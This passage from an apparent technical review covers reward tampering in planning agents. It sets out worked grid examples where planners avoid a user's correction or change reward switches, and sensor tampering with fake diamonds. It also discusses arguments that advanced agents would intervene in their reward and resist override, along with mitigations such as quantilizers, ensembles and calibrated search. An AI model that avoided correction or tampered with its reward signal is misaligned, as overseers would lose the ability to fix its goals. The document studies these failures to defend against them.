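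The paper illustrates them with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user intends a reward of +1 for each diamond in the area and −1 for each rock, at every step. By mistake, the initial reward function gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Two squares act as switches that reverse these settings when the agent steps on them. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both settings.

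These numbers are invented to show how each planner chooses. The grid has two rocks and one diamond, the episode lasts 50 steps, and objects start to count once the agent has put the last one in place. If the agent collects the objects by the direct route, which crosses the user's square, they count for 40 steps. If it walks around the user, they count for 36, and if it changes a switch and collects everything, they count for 30.

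| Plan | Reward received | Score by the initial function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, change the diamond switch, collect all three objects | 90 | 30 | −30 |
| Avoid the user, collect both rocks | 72 | 72 | −72 |
| Cross the user's square, then collect the diamond | 40 | −40 | 40 |
| Cross the user's square, then collect both rocks | −80 | 80 | −80 |

A planner that predicts its future reward signal picks the first plan, which yields a reward of 90. It collects every object because it has made both kinds rewarding.

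The foreseeing planner scores plans with the initial function. It rules out the last plan because it predicts that it would go for the diamond after the correction. Of the other three, walking around the user and collecting rocks scores highest, at 72. With this plan, the planner leaves the switches alone, but it also keeps its reward function from being corrected, and the user gets −72.

The change-ignoring planner also uses the initial function, but it treats the last plan as possible. That plan scores 80, so the agent starts along the direct route and crosses the user's square. Its function then changes to one that rewards diamonds. The agent plans again and collects the diamond, and the user gets 40.

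#### Where the change-ignoring planner falls short

The change-ignoring planner neither avoids nor seeks correction. In the example, it gets corrected only because the user is on its route. Suppose the user stands two squares to the side, so that a visit costs four steps. Going straight for the rocks then scores 80 and visiting the user first scores 72, so the agent never visits and the user gets −80. If a switch lay on the direct route, the agent would step on it just as readily. The same indifference made the ignorant agent of 2016 risky, but here it also lets people correct the agent.

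Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the planners according to the circumstances. The foreseeing planner protects its reward function from accidents, while the change-ignoring planner lets people update it. The change-ignoring planner is also simpler to program because it doesn't have to predict its later reward functions. But it can waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area that it has to remove after an update. It also won't avoid an irreversible step in case its instructions change.

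#### Assumptions behind the result

The argument that the foreseeing planner's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it rests on three assumptions:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents can read it, the planner might gain from changing it, for instance to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- **The reward function carries no information about what will happen next.** If the user's updates reveal useful facts, the foreseeing planner might provoke updates to learn from them.
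- **The reward depends only on the state of the world.** A function that paid for having a particular future reward function would bring the problem back.

The change-ignoring planner needs only the first and third conditions, provided it also assumes it won't observe later reward functions. An assessor has to check these conditions for each system. For example, a company's agent whose instructions are public fails the first.

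### Planners that learn the intended function

A planner can also treat the reward function as unknown. A direct learner starts with probabilities for several possible intended functions and updates them when the user provides information. In the version of the grid where visiting the user takes four steps, suppose the planner thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds. Without a visit, every choice has an expected score of 0. After a visit, it would score 72 if the user wants rocks and 36 if the user wants diamonds, for an average of 54, so it visits the user to ask.

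*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same idea to the reward signal, treating it as evidence about the true utility function. Tampering with the signal makes it poor evidence, so the agent gains nothing by doing so.

The weak point is how the planner interprets the evidence. The planner never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how likely each user response is under each possible intention, and the designer has to specify this. If the specification is wrong, the planner may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also press the user for information in harmful ways, such as forceful questioning. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent learning from people might influence them to make its job easier, for example by giving them a drug.

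A counterfactual planner avoids part of this problem. It predicts which reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and optimizes that function. But it will ignore a real update that wouldn't have happened under the fixed policy, and its predictions require a lot of computation.

Here is how the designs compare, when their assumptions hold:

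| What scores the plan | Rewrites the reward function for a higher score? | Avoids correction? | Seeks information from the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted future signal | yes | yes, if correction lowers the signal | only if it raises the signal |
| Present function, foreseeing planner | no | yes | no |
| Present function, change-ignoring planner | no | no | no |
| Estimate of the intended function | no | no, but it may disregard a correction | yes |
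| Function the user would have set | no | no, but it may disregard a correction | yes |

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the last two designs with the change-ignoring one. The planner learns what the user intends but ignores the possibility that someone will change its learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch it off and set the reward function directly, and the planner has no incentive to prevent this.

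### Tampering with what the reward function sees

Current-reward optimization doesn't stop an agent from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without driving there. The current reward function gives a high score to a plan that exploits the bug, and so would any later copy of that function.

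In a second grid, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can step on a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by adding a fake diamond to each of the four squares in its view and then looking at the goal area.

Giving the reward function a separate camera can make sensor tampering worse. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering it also blocks the agent's view, which the agent may need. With two cameras, the agent can cover the one that determines its reward and still see through the other.

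#### Scoring the whole history

One solution is a reward function that takes the complete record of actions and observations as input, so it can detect that the agent stepped on the fake-diamond square. If a fixed sequence of actions and responses reliably completes the task, some history-based function rewards only following that sequence. In the grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, moving right, and then stopping. But a designer who can write that function already knows the solution and could program it directly. A useful function would have to recognize success on routes that nobody has planned, and nobody has a general method for writing one.

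#### Scoring what the agent believes

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. Hibbard gives the example of being content because he believes the dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them.

If the utility depends on one yes-or-no fact, the formula is

utility = P(yes) · u(yes) + P(no) · u(no)

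where the probabilities come from the model, given everything the agent has done and observed. Suppose a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and no diamond is worth 0. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens remembers doing so. Its view shows a diamond, but its model might put the probability of a real one at 2%, so the plan scores 0.02.

The designer has to define the utility before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as images of a person or a written address, which it later matches to parts of the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails. Hibbard shows that this works in two examples but does not prove that it works in general. The world model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters first, such as an agent shooting itself because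 it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues identify two further conditions. First, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, even though the world model may change how it stores them. For example, one version might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. A planner that foresees this has a reason to keep its world model from changing, while one that ignores such changes doesn't. Second, the beliefs have to contain the relevant fact. A world model trained to predict observations keeps track of the real diamonds only if some future observation could reveal them.

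These conditions matter for planners that compare predicted camera images, or features of them, with a picture of the goal. If a plan puts a photograph of a tidy table in front of the camera, the predicted image might match the goal picture very well. If the planner instead scored the estimated positions of the objects, and its world model distinguished photographed objects from real ones, the photograph would not raise the plan's score.

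### When the planner has to learn its reward from the signal

Current-reward optimization assumes that the planner has a reward function to apply to predicted states, but many planners have only a reward model trained on the rewards they received. If the agent steps on a switch by accident and its reward jumps, the reward model learns to predict high reward for pressing the switch. Scoring plans with the current reward model then favours tampering, even though the code never uses a future reward function.

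*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent will face this problem even before it tampers. If people send a reward whenever the world satisfies them, the agent may form two explanations. One is that reward comes from the satisfying state of the world, and the other is that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute the second, because someone sent a reward in every rewarded state on record. The agent could test the explanations by tampering once to see whether its reward rises. It would rise, which supports the second explanation.

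In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) restate the result in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, saying that if tampering and self-preservation are feasible, together they are the best strategy for maximizing reward. They prefer to respond by building systems that explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and using these to check agents' actions.

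One reply is Turner's argument that training on reward needn't produce an agent that pursues reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection. As explained earlier, Turner's argument applies to trained policies, not to planners.

A second reply is that the agent need not infer its goal from the reward. If an engineer writes the reward function as a fixed calculation on predicted states, the agent has no ambiguity to resolve. That works for diamonds in a goal area, but nobody can write such a formula for a helpful answer. Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies including short planning horizons, imitation of people, aversion to risk, and inferring goals from human behaviour, and they have concerns about each. They derive their conclusion from "a few assumptions" about the agent, so it doesn't show that today's planners behave this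 way. Everitt and colleagues judged in 2021 that most reinforcement learning agents lacked the capability for serious tampering.

### Modification-considering value learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tried to keep tampered rewards out of the training data. They applied their method to two standard learners. DDQN estimates the value of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. TD3 handles continuous actions and trains a policy to choose actions with high estimated value. Neither searches through sequences of actions, but the method selects training data using the kind of score a planner would use.

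Each time the agent acts, the program does the following:

1. It compares the reward received with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold, it adds the experience to the training data.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner and trains each for thousands of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs the two resulting policies in a model of the environment and scores both with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
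4. If the policy trained with the new experience scores at least as well, the program keeps the experience. If not, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

As in TD-MPC2, the score is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards over n steps plus the value function's estimate of the reward after that. In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds task, a switch makes each rock appear to give a reward of +10 instead of −1. The first time the agent gets +10, the reward model is off by 11, so the program compares a copy of the agent that learns from the experience with one that doesn't. The copy that learns from it starts collecting rocks, which the current reward model still scores at −1 each. The other copy collects diamonds and scores higher, so the program discards the experience.

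#### The seven tasks

| Task | Intended behaviour | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | move a box upwards | a square at the bottom pays +5 |
| Absent Supervisor | reach a goal without taking a forbidden shortcut | the penalty applies only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | water tomatoes | a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | collect diamonds | a switch makes rocks pay +10 |
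| Reacher | move a robot arm to a target | staying in one small area for 15 steps pays +50 |
| Ant | make a four-legged robot run | hard impacts at speed trigger a false sensor bonus |
| HalfCheetah | make a two-legged robot run | running with the front tip very low triggers a false sensor bonus |

Opryshko and colleagues ran ten training runs per task. The ordinary learners exploited the loopholes. In all seven tasks, learners with the new check performed the intended task about as well on average as a learner trained on the true reward, though slightly worse in HalfCheetah. On the three robot tasks, training with the check took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

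They also tested a simpler form of current-reward optimization, which freezes the reward model after the initial training, trains the policy and value function on that model's predictions, and accepts all new experience. This did as well as the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, the frozen model was inaccurate, and nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, so predicted return rose far above anything achievable while real performance collapsed. Freezing a reward function prevents tampering from changing it, but a strong optimizer can still find and exploit its errors.

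#### Why the method needs clean data

Without initial training on loophole-free data, the method did no better than an ordinary learner, because the reward model had no earlier standard for scoring the loophole. In Box Moving, a few runs avoided the loophole after 100 training steps on loophole-free data, and all runs did after 300. For the four grid tasks, the researchers collected this data in versions with the loophole removed. For the robot tasks, data from random movements was enough, because those movements rarely trigger the bonus.

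This doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe, because each reward in clean data still fits both explanations. The method works because a small network trained without examples of the loophole has no basis for predicting a bonus there. A system that had learned from other sources what the switch does might predict the bonus before trying the switch.

#### An undeceived world model

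In Tomato Watering, clean data wasn't enough, because the bucket changes what the agent observes and a reward model based on those observations can't distinguish a watered field from the illusion. The check worked only when the researchers gave it a transition model that tracks the real state of the tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. This setup implements Hibbard's proposal, except that the researchers supplied the accurate model by hand.

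They used the true simulator to score the policies on most tasks. A learned model worked equally well in Box Moving, the only task on which they tried one. They left developing accurate models for more complex tasks to future work.

#### What the guarantee covers

If the score is always within ε of the true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. When the scoring uses the true simulator, ε depends on the largest errors in the reward model (ε_R) and the value function (ε_Q):

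ε = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

With the grid-task settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. If the reward model is off by at most 0.05 and the value function by at most 1, then ε is about 1.0, and the guarantee covers only losses above 2. Rewards between −1 and 1 allow returns up to 20, so a loss of 10% of the maximum return could fall outside the guarantee. The actual errors are probably smaller, since the same evaluator scores both policies and its errors partly cancel. But ε_R is the worst error over all states, which may well occur at the loophole.

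### A protected function can still be the wrong one

In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the foreseeing planner protects its reward function perfectly, but the user gets −72. Everitt and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that protection is "of little consolation" if the original utility function is bad. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model has learned to give boosts high reward, their check will accept experience that leads to more boosts. The same applies to errors in an unaltered reward function and to reward models that learned the wrong goal from the start.

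In the grid, the initial reward function gives 72 for collecting rocks and −40 for being corrected. If the user has a 30% chance of stepping in at the start, the foreseeing planner's expected score is 0.7 × 72 − 0.3 × 40, or about 38. Preventing the correction would raise its expected score by about 34, so the planner will do so if it loses fewer than 34 points in the process.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent has an incentive to make an override less likely under almost any goal, as long as it considers the goal settled and sees no value in being corrected. Even a well-specified goal of human welfare doesn't remove this incentive, since an agent can make an override less likely without harming anyone. Clark shows that the incentive exists, but not that current systems act on it. The argument also doesn't cover agents that are uncertain about their goals. Such agents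 may prefer to accept an override because it tells them something about those goals.

Builders who expect to correct their reward function will usually want a change-ignoring planner. They must then make sure that corrections reach the planner, since it won't ask for them, and add other safeguards against accidental damage to the reward function. A planner that learns the intended function will ask for corrections, but how well it does so depends on how well its designer has described what people's responses mean.

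### A design checklist

1. **List everything that determines the reward.** This includes the program, its settings, the sensors, the training data and the people who give feedback. Note which of these the planner's actions can reach.
2. **Read the line of code that adds up the score.** It should apply the present reward function to predicted states, not predict future readings of the signal. The value function at the end of the plan needs the same treatment, so train it on rewards recalculated with the present function and not on the rewards in the log.
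3. **Decide whether the planner should foresee changes to its reward function.** If it predicts its own later behaviour after an update, test whether it avoids updates.
4. **Score estimates of the world where possible.** A plan that covers the camera should score badly. If the reward function reads the planner's internal states, test it again after each update to the world model.
5. **Hold back surprising rewards.** When a reward differs sharply from the prediction, keep that experience out of the training data until a person or an automatic comparison has checked it. The check needs some data from before any tampering was possible.
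6. **Test with a harmless loophole.** In a simulator, add a switch that raises the reward, and a user who corrects a deliberately wrong reward function. Place the user on the direct route in some runs and to the side in others. A planner that takes the detour in the first case is avoiding correction. One that never visits in the second case will need someone to bring corrections to it.
7. **Restrict access anyway.** Keep the reward program and its logs where the planner can't write to them. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold against arbitrarily capable agents, but these measures protect against accidents and against mistakes in the other six steps.

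## Limiting how hard the planner searches

Even when a planner scores plans with the right reward function, its evaluator makes mistakes, and harder search makes the planner act on more of them. The builder controls how hard the planner searches through the temperature, the number of candidates, the share of candidates that count as elites, and the depth of lookahead. Bakshi and Bose suggest treating the first three as a single limit on how hard the planner optimizes against the evaluator, and setting that limit by how well the evaluator ranks the planner's own proposals.

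These three settings can share a budget because each changes how far the planner's weights move from equal weights. If wᵢ is the factor by which the planner multiplies the weight of plan i, the distance moved is

s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

Without search, s is 0. Spreading the weight evenly over the best k of N plans gives s = √(N/k − 1). With 256 plans, s is 1 if the weight is spread over the best half and about 16 if it is all on the single best plan.

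Lookahead depth needs its own test because longer plans rely more on the world model's predictions and less on the value function, and s doesn't measure either kind of reliance. The tester can keep the other settings fixed and compare true return at several depths.

### Quantilizers

One way to limit search is to stop choosing the top-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the q-quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A q-quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, for example those a human operator would probably take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top share q.

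A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. So if each action causes some hidden amount of harm, which can be zero but not negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose human operators of a warehouse robot cause one accident in 100,000 tasks, and each accident costs $1 million, for an expected cost of $10 per task. The robot's evaluator estimates the value of each plan but ignores accidents. With q = 0.01, the worst case is that every accident-prone plan falls in the top 1% by score. The accident rate then rises to 1 in 1,000, and the expected cost rises to $1,000 per task. A planner that always took the top-scoring plan could cause an accident on every task.

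Whether q = 0.01 is worthwhile depends on how much the better plans gain. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $500, the results are:

| q | Average score of the chosen plan | Highest expected accident cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $0 | $10 | −$10 |
| 0.1 | $877 | $100 | $777 |
| 0.01 | $1,333 | $1,000 | $333 |
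| 0.001 | $1,684 | $10,000 | −$8,316 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but raises the score by less than the previous cut did. If the operators' accident rate were ten times higher, setting q = 0.01 would not rule out a large loss.

Best-of-100 obeys the same hundredfold limit. Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under such a limit. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n comes closer to a quantilizer, but drawing 1,000 plans and picking one of the top ten at random takes ten times as much computation as best-of-100.

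#### Where the bound is weak

The bound's usefulness depends on how rare accidents are under the trusted distribution. If operators cause an accident in one task out of 50, a hundredfold limit allows an accident rate of up to 200%, which is no restriction.

The bound also weakens over several decisions. Suppose an accident requires two unusual actions in a row, and operators take each one once in 1,000 opportunities and both about once in a million. A planner that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01 could take each one 10% of the time and both 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as operators take both. Quantilizing whole plans restores the original bound but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step problems and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.

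Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the score can underrate an action. Without one, the trusted distribution may look acceptable on average only because a few extremely beneficial actions make up for frequent harm, and a quantilizer could drop those actions and keep the harm. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

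A quantilizer limits hidden harm by choosing its action at random. Adding a penalty for unlikely actions to the score doesn't give the same protection. *when to use quantilization* explains that a planner maximizing the combined score still tends to choose a single action, which may carry all the hidden harm.

In Carey's experiments, quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize a flawed reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation in only one. In that task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the flawed reward measured how far it leaned. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer learned from the better demonstrations. In a car-driving task and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee.

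### Pessimism and ensembles

A planner can also keep searching hard but lower the scores of plans the evaluator may be wrong about, which is called pessimism. The usual way to find such plans is to train several evaluators, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree.

Suppose five reward models score a bad answer 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 9.0, and all score a good answer 3.0. The bad answer has the higher mean, 3.4, because of one faulty model. Using the lowest score instead gives the bad answer 1.9, so the good answer wins. The good answer also wins if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, which gives the bad answer about −0.5 and leaves the good answer at 3.0.

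*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these three rules with five reward models trained on the same labels from different random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, quality did not decline under the lowest score or the variance penalty. It did decline under the mean when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Ensembles improved on single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

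In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found more limited benefits with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarization task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the ensemble with separate pretraining.

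#### Why the members make the same mistakes

Models trained on the same labels can all learn the same misleading feature, such as the length of an answer. They then all give a long, bad answer a high score, and no rule for combining their scores can reveal the problem.

Models can also share mistakes that aren't in the labels. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, disagreement among five reward models understated the real spread of errors by a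 factor of up to 2.8.

Ensembles can still remove errors specific to one network. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) averages a planner's predicted return over two value functions and four world models, which made the planner less able to exploit an error in any one of them. Adding a penalty for disagreement among them when the agent acted did not improve its performance on four humanoid tasks.

#### A penalty that made a robot less safe

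*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested a penalty on plans about which several world models disagreed. A simulated robot had to cross a room with fixed and moving obstacles, and its planner compared 50 action sequences at each step. The robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes without the penalty and in 34% with it. The models disagreed most where the robot's motion was hard to predict, which had little to do with where the obstacles were, so the penalty pushed the robot into predictable but dangerous places.

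Other penalties worked much better with the same planner. Penalizing closeness to obstacles cut the collision rate to 1%, and a small network trained on past collisions cut it to 14%. A simple check on recorded data would have shown the difference in advance. Given a dangerous state and a safe one, the disagreement signal ranked the dangerous state higher only 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the trained network. Wang suggests rejecting any signal that scores below 65% on this check. Wang also expects disagreement to work better when the robot can observe everything and its motion is smooth.

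#### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-n without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the language model. The small network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and the program subtracts the size of the error from the reward. Training requires only prompts and generated answers, not human labels.

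They tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

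The small network was trained only on GSM8K prompts, so the other two benchmarks tested whether the penalty would carry over to new kinds of question. It did, but on both it worked better without the reward model's score. The penalty also favours answers in the format the prompt asks for, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

A small network that reproduces the activations more closely isn't necessarily better. Versions that did this also matched the activations more closely on unfamiliar answers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly.

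### Setting the temperature from 100 ranked pairs

Pessimism changes the scores. Bakshi and Bose also derived a rule for how far a planner should act on the scores it has. They consider one decision with N proposals and measure gains relative to the average proposal. If eᵢ is the evaluator's error on plan i and σₑ is the standard deviation of these errors, then

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ · s

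The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The difference between the two gains is the average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē), where ē is the mean error, so an error shared by all the plans cancels out. By the inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes, which are s and σₑ. The bound is exact when the evaluator overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the planner gives it.

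The guaranteed gain is therefore the predicted gain minus σₑ · s. With 256 normally distributed scores, a score spread of 1 and an error spread of 0.5, it works out like this:

| Plans that share the weight | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| best 128 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| best 64 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| best 32 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| best 8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
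| best 1 | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

The best possible guarantee comes from slightly different weights, called χ² (chi-squared) weights:

wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c) / λ)

Plans that score below a cutoff c get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to their distance above it. Bakshi and Bose prove that the temperature λ is optimal when λ · s = σₑ. If the spread of the errors is at least as large as that of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, so the planner shouldn't search.

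A builder doesn't know σₑ, so the rule estimates it:

1. Before deployment, draw 100 pairs of plans from the planner's own proposals and have someone rank each pair.
2. Find the share of pairs that the evaluator ranks the same way, and convert it to the correlation ρ, as in the test for evaluator exploitation.
3. If ρ is zero or less, don't search.
4. Otherwise, at each decision, multiply the standard deviation of the plans' scores by √(1 − ρ²) to estimate σₑ.
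5. Adjust λ until λ · s equals that estimate, then execute the first action of the weighted average plan.

If scores are normally distributed, the planner keeps roughly the best 20% of its proposals when agreement is 90%, about the best 70% when it is 73%, and nearly all of them when it is 52%.

When Bakshi and Bose gave the rule the true error spread, it did at least as well as the average proposal at all 2,042 states. When they estimated the spread from 100 correctly ranked pairs, the rule fell short of the average proposal by at most 0.22 standard deviations of true return in 12 of 13 settings. It can do worse with a real calibration, because one estimate covers every state and the evaluator may be much less accurate in some of them.

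### How the fixes compare

Bakshi and Bose ran several fixes on the same robot tasks. The first row has no search, and the next three use the hard-search temperature. The drawer appears twice, with 500 synthetic labels and with 300 human ones:

| True return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
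| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Ensemble mean minus one standard deviation | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| χ² weights on the ensemble mean | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| χ² weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Rule calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Optimistic planner | 423 | 195 | 260 | 129 | 68 |

The ensemble penalty helped a lot on the drawer task with synthetic labels. Hard search had taken the arm into a corner that the reward models overrated, but their predictions differed there, so the penalty lowered the scores of plans that led to it. On the plate task, and on the drawer task with human labels, the models' predictions for the wrong plans were mostly similar, so the penalty did little.

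The calibrated rule was the safest. With it, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. With human labels on the drawer, the rule turned search off. But it lost some return on the window task, where harder search helps, and did worse than the imitation policy on HalfCheetah. The imitation policy also beat every fix in the table on the drawer and plate tasks. When the rule turns search off, the agent still executes the average of 256 noisy plans, so a builder would do better to switch to the policy's own action.

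The optimistic planner in the last row adds the ensemble's disagreement to the score as a bonus instead of subtracting it. *UBP2* (2026) uses this bonus to collect informative labels during training, when trying uncertain plans is useful. After deployment, the bonus steers the planner toward the plans whose scores are most uncertain. The bonus wasn't the only cause of the collapse, because the same planner also failed without it.

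#### When the same person labels and calibrates

The calibrated results in the table come from pairs ranked by true return, which a real robot wouldn't have. When the person who had labelled the reward model's training data ranked the pairs instead, the rule made the planner search too hard, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, the planner barely searched, and the drawer opened in all 10.

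Random mistakes in the rankings lower the agreement and make the rule more cautious, but mistakes that the person shares with the reward model raise it and make the rule less cautious. For example, someone who thinks any movement near the handle is progress will teach this to the reward model and later confirm its errors.

Leaving out the many ties made the problem worse. With a correction for the ties, the first person's rankings also led to 10 successes out of 10.

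### Labelling the planner's own plans

These fixes all leave the evaluator unchanged. The largest improvement came from taking some of the labeled pairs from the planner's own episodes. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model for the drawer task on 250 pairs from the original recordings, ran the planner against it, and labeled 250 more pairs from the resulting episodes. With all 500 labels, hard search got a return of 834, compared with 504 when all the labels came from the recordings. With the ensemble penalty added, the return rose to 975 and the planner opened the drawer in all 10 runs. This beat the imitation policy and was about as good as using 2,000 labels from the recordings. They tested the method only on this task, with synthetic labels.

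Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues studied the same question for language models in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). Optimizing against the current evaluator gives a distribution with the same exponential weights as MPPI. They start from this distribution and shift probability towards its rare outputs, including those that would become common if the evaluator changed slightly, as it will after relabelling.

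In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the evaluator rewarded agreeing with the user. The model was wrong only 3.1% of the time, so ordinary samples rarely contained the answers that the evaluator overrated. When the evaluator was corrected using 256 labels on ordinary samples, optimizing against it still gave an error rate above 33%. With 256 labels on samples from a shifted distribution, the error rate was 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws from the shifted distribution and more than 14,000 from the ordinary one.

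In another experiment, a model wrote clinical notes, and the evaluator rewarded complete records even when the vital signs were invented. The researchers used eight labelled notes to rewrite the evaluator's instructions. When those were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after training. When they came from the shifted distribution, the share fell to 1.0%. A language model, not a physician, supplied the labels. Both experiments optimized the model itself and didn't search at decision time, but the designer of a planner faces the same choice of what to label.

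### Which remedy to use

| What the tests show | What to try |
|---|---|
| True return rises with search strength, then falls | a temperature or n near the peak, or the calibrated rule |
| The evaluator's score for executed episodes rises while true return falls | an ensemble penalty, then labels on those episodes |
| Both fall | gentler search, since ensemble members may agree on the bad plans |
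| Every ensemble member scores a failure highly | new labels from someone who didn't label the original data |
| Rare, serious harm that the score doesn't measure | a quantilizer over whole plans, or a penalty tested against past failures |
| Predicted and executed trajectories differ | a shorter horizon, or the round-trip check for world models |
| The planner also loses with the true reward | a different horizon or better proposals |

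These remedies can be combined, but each adds settings that need testing. After any change to the evaluator or the policy, the builder should rank a new set of proposal pairs.

Sometimes the planner should not search at all. Search doesn't help if the evaluator ranks the planner's proposals no better than chance, or if a planner with the true reward can't beat the policy acting alone. If the evaluator is wrong about common plans, even mild selection does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs an example in which random choice earns a true reward of 0.31. A method that can make only limited changes to the original distribution raises the evaluator's score to 0.87 but lowers the true reward to 0.04.

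## Choosing between explicit search and a trained policy

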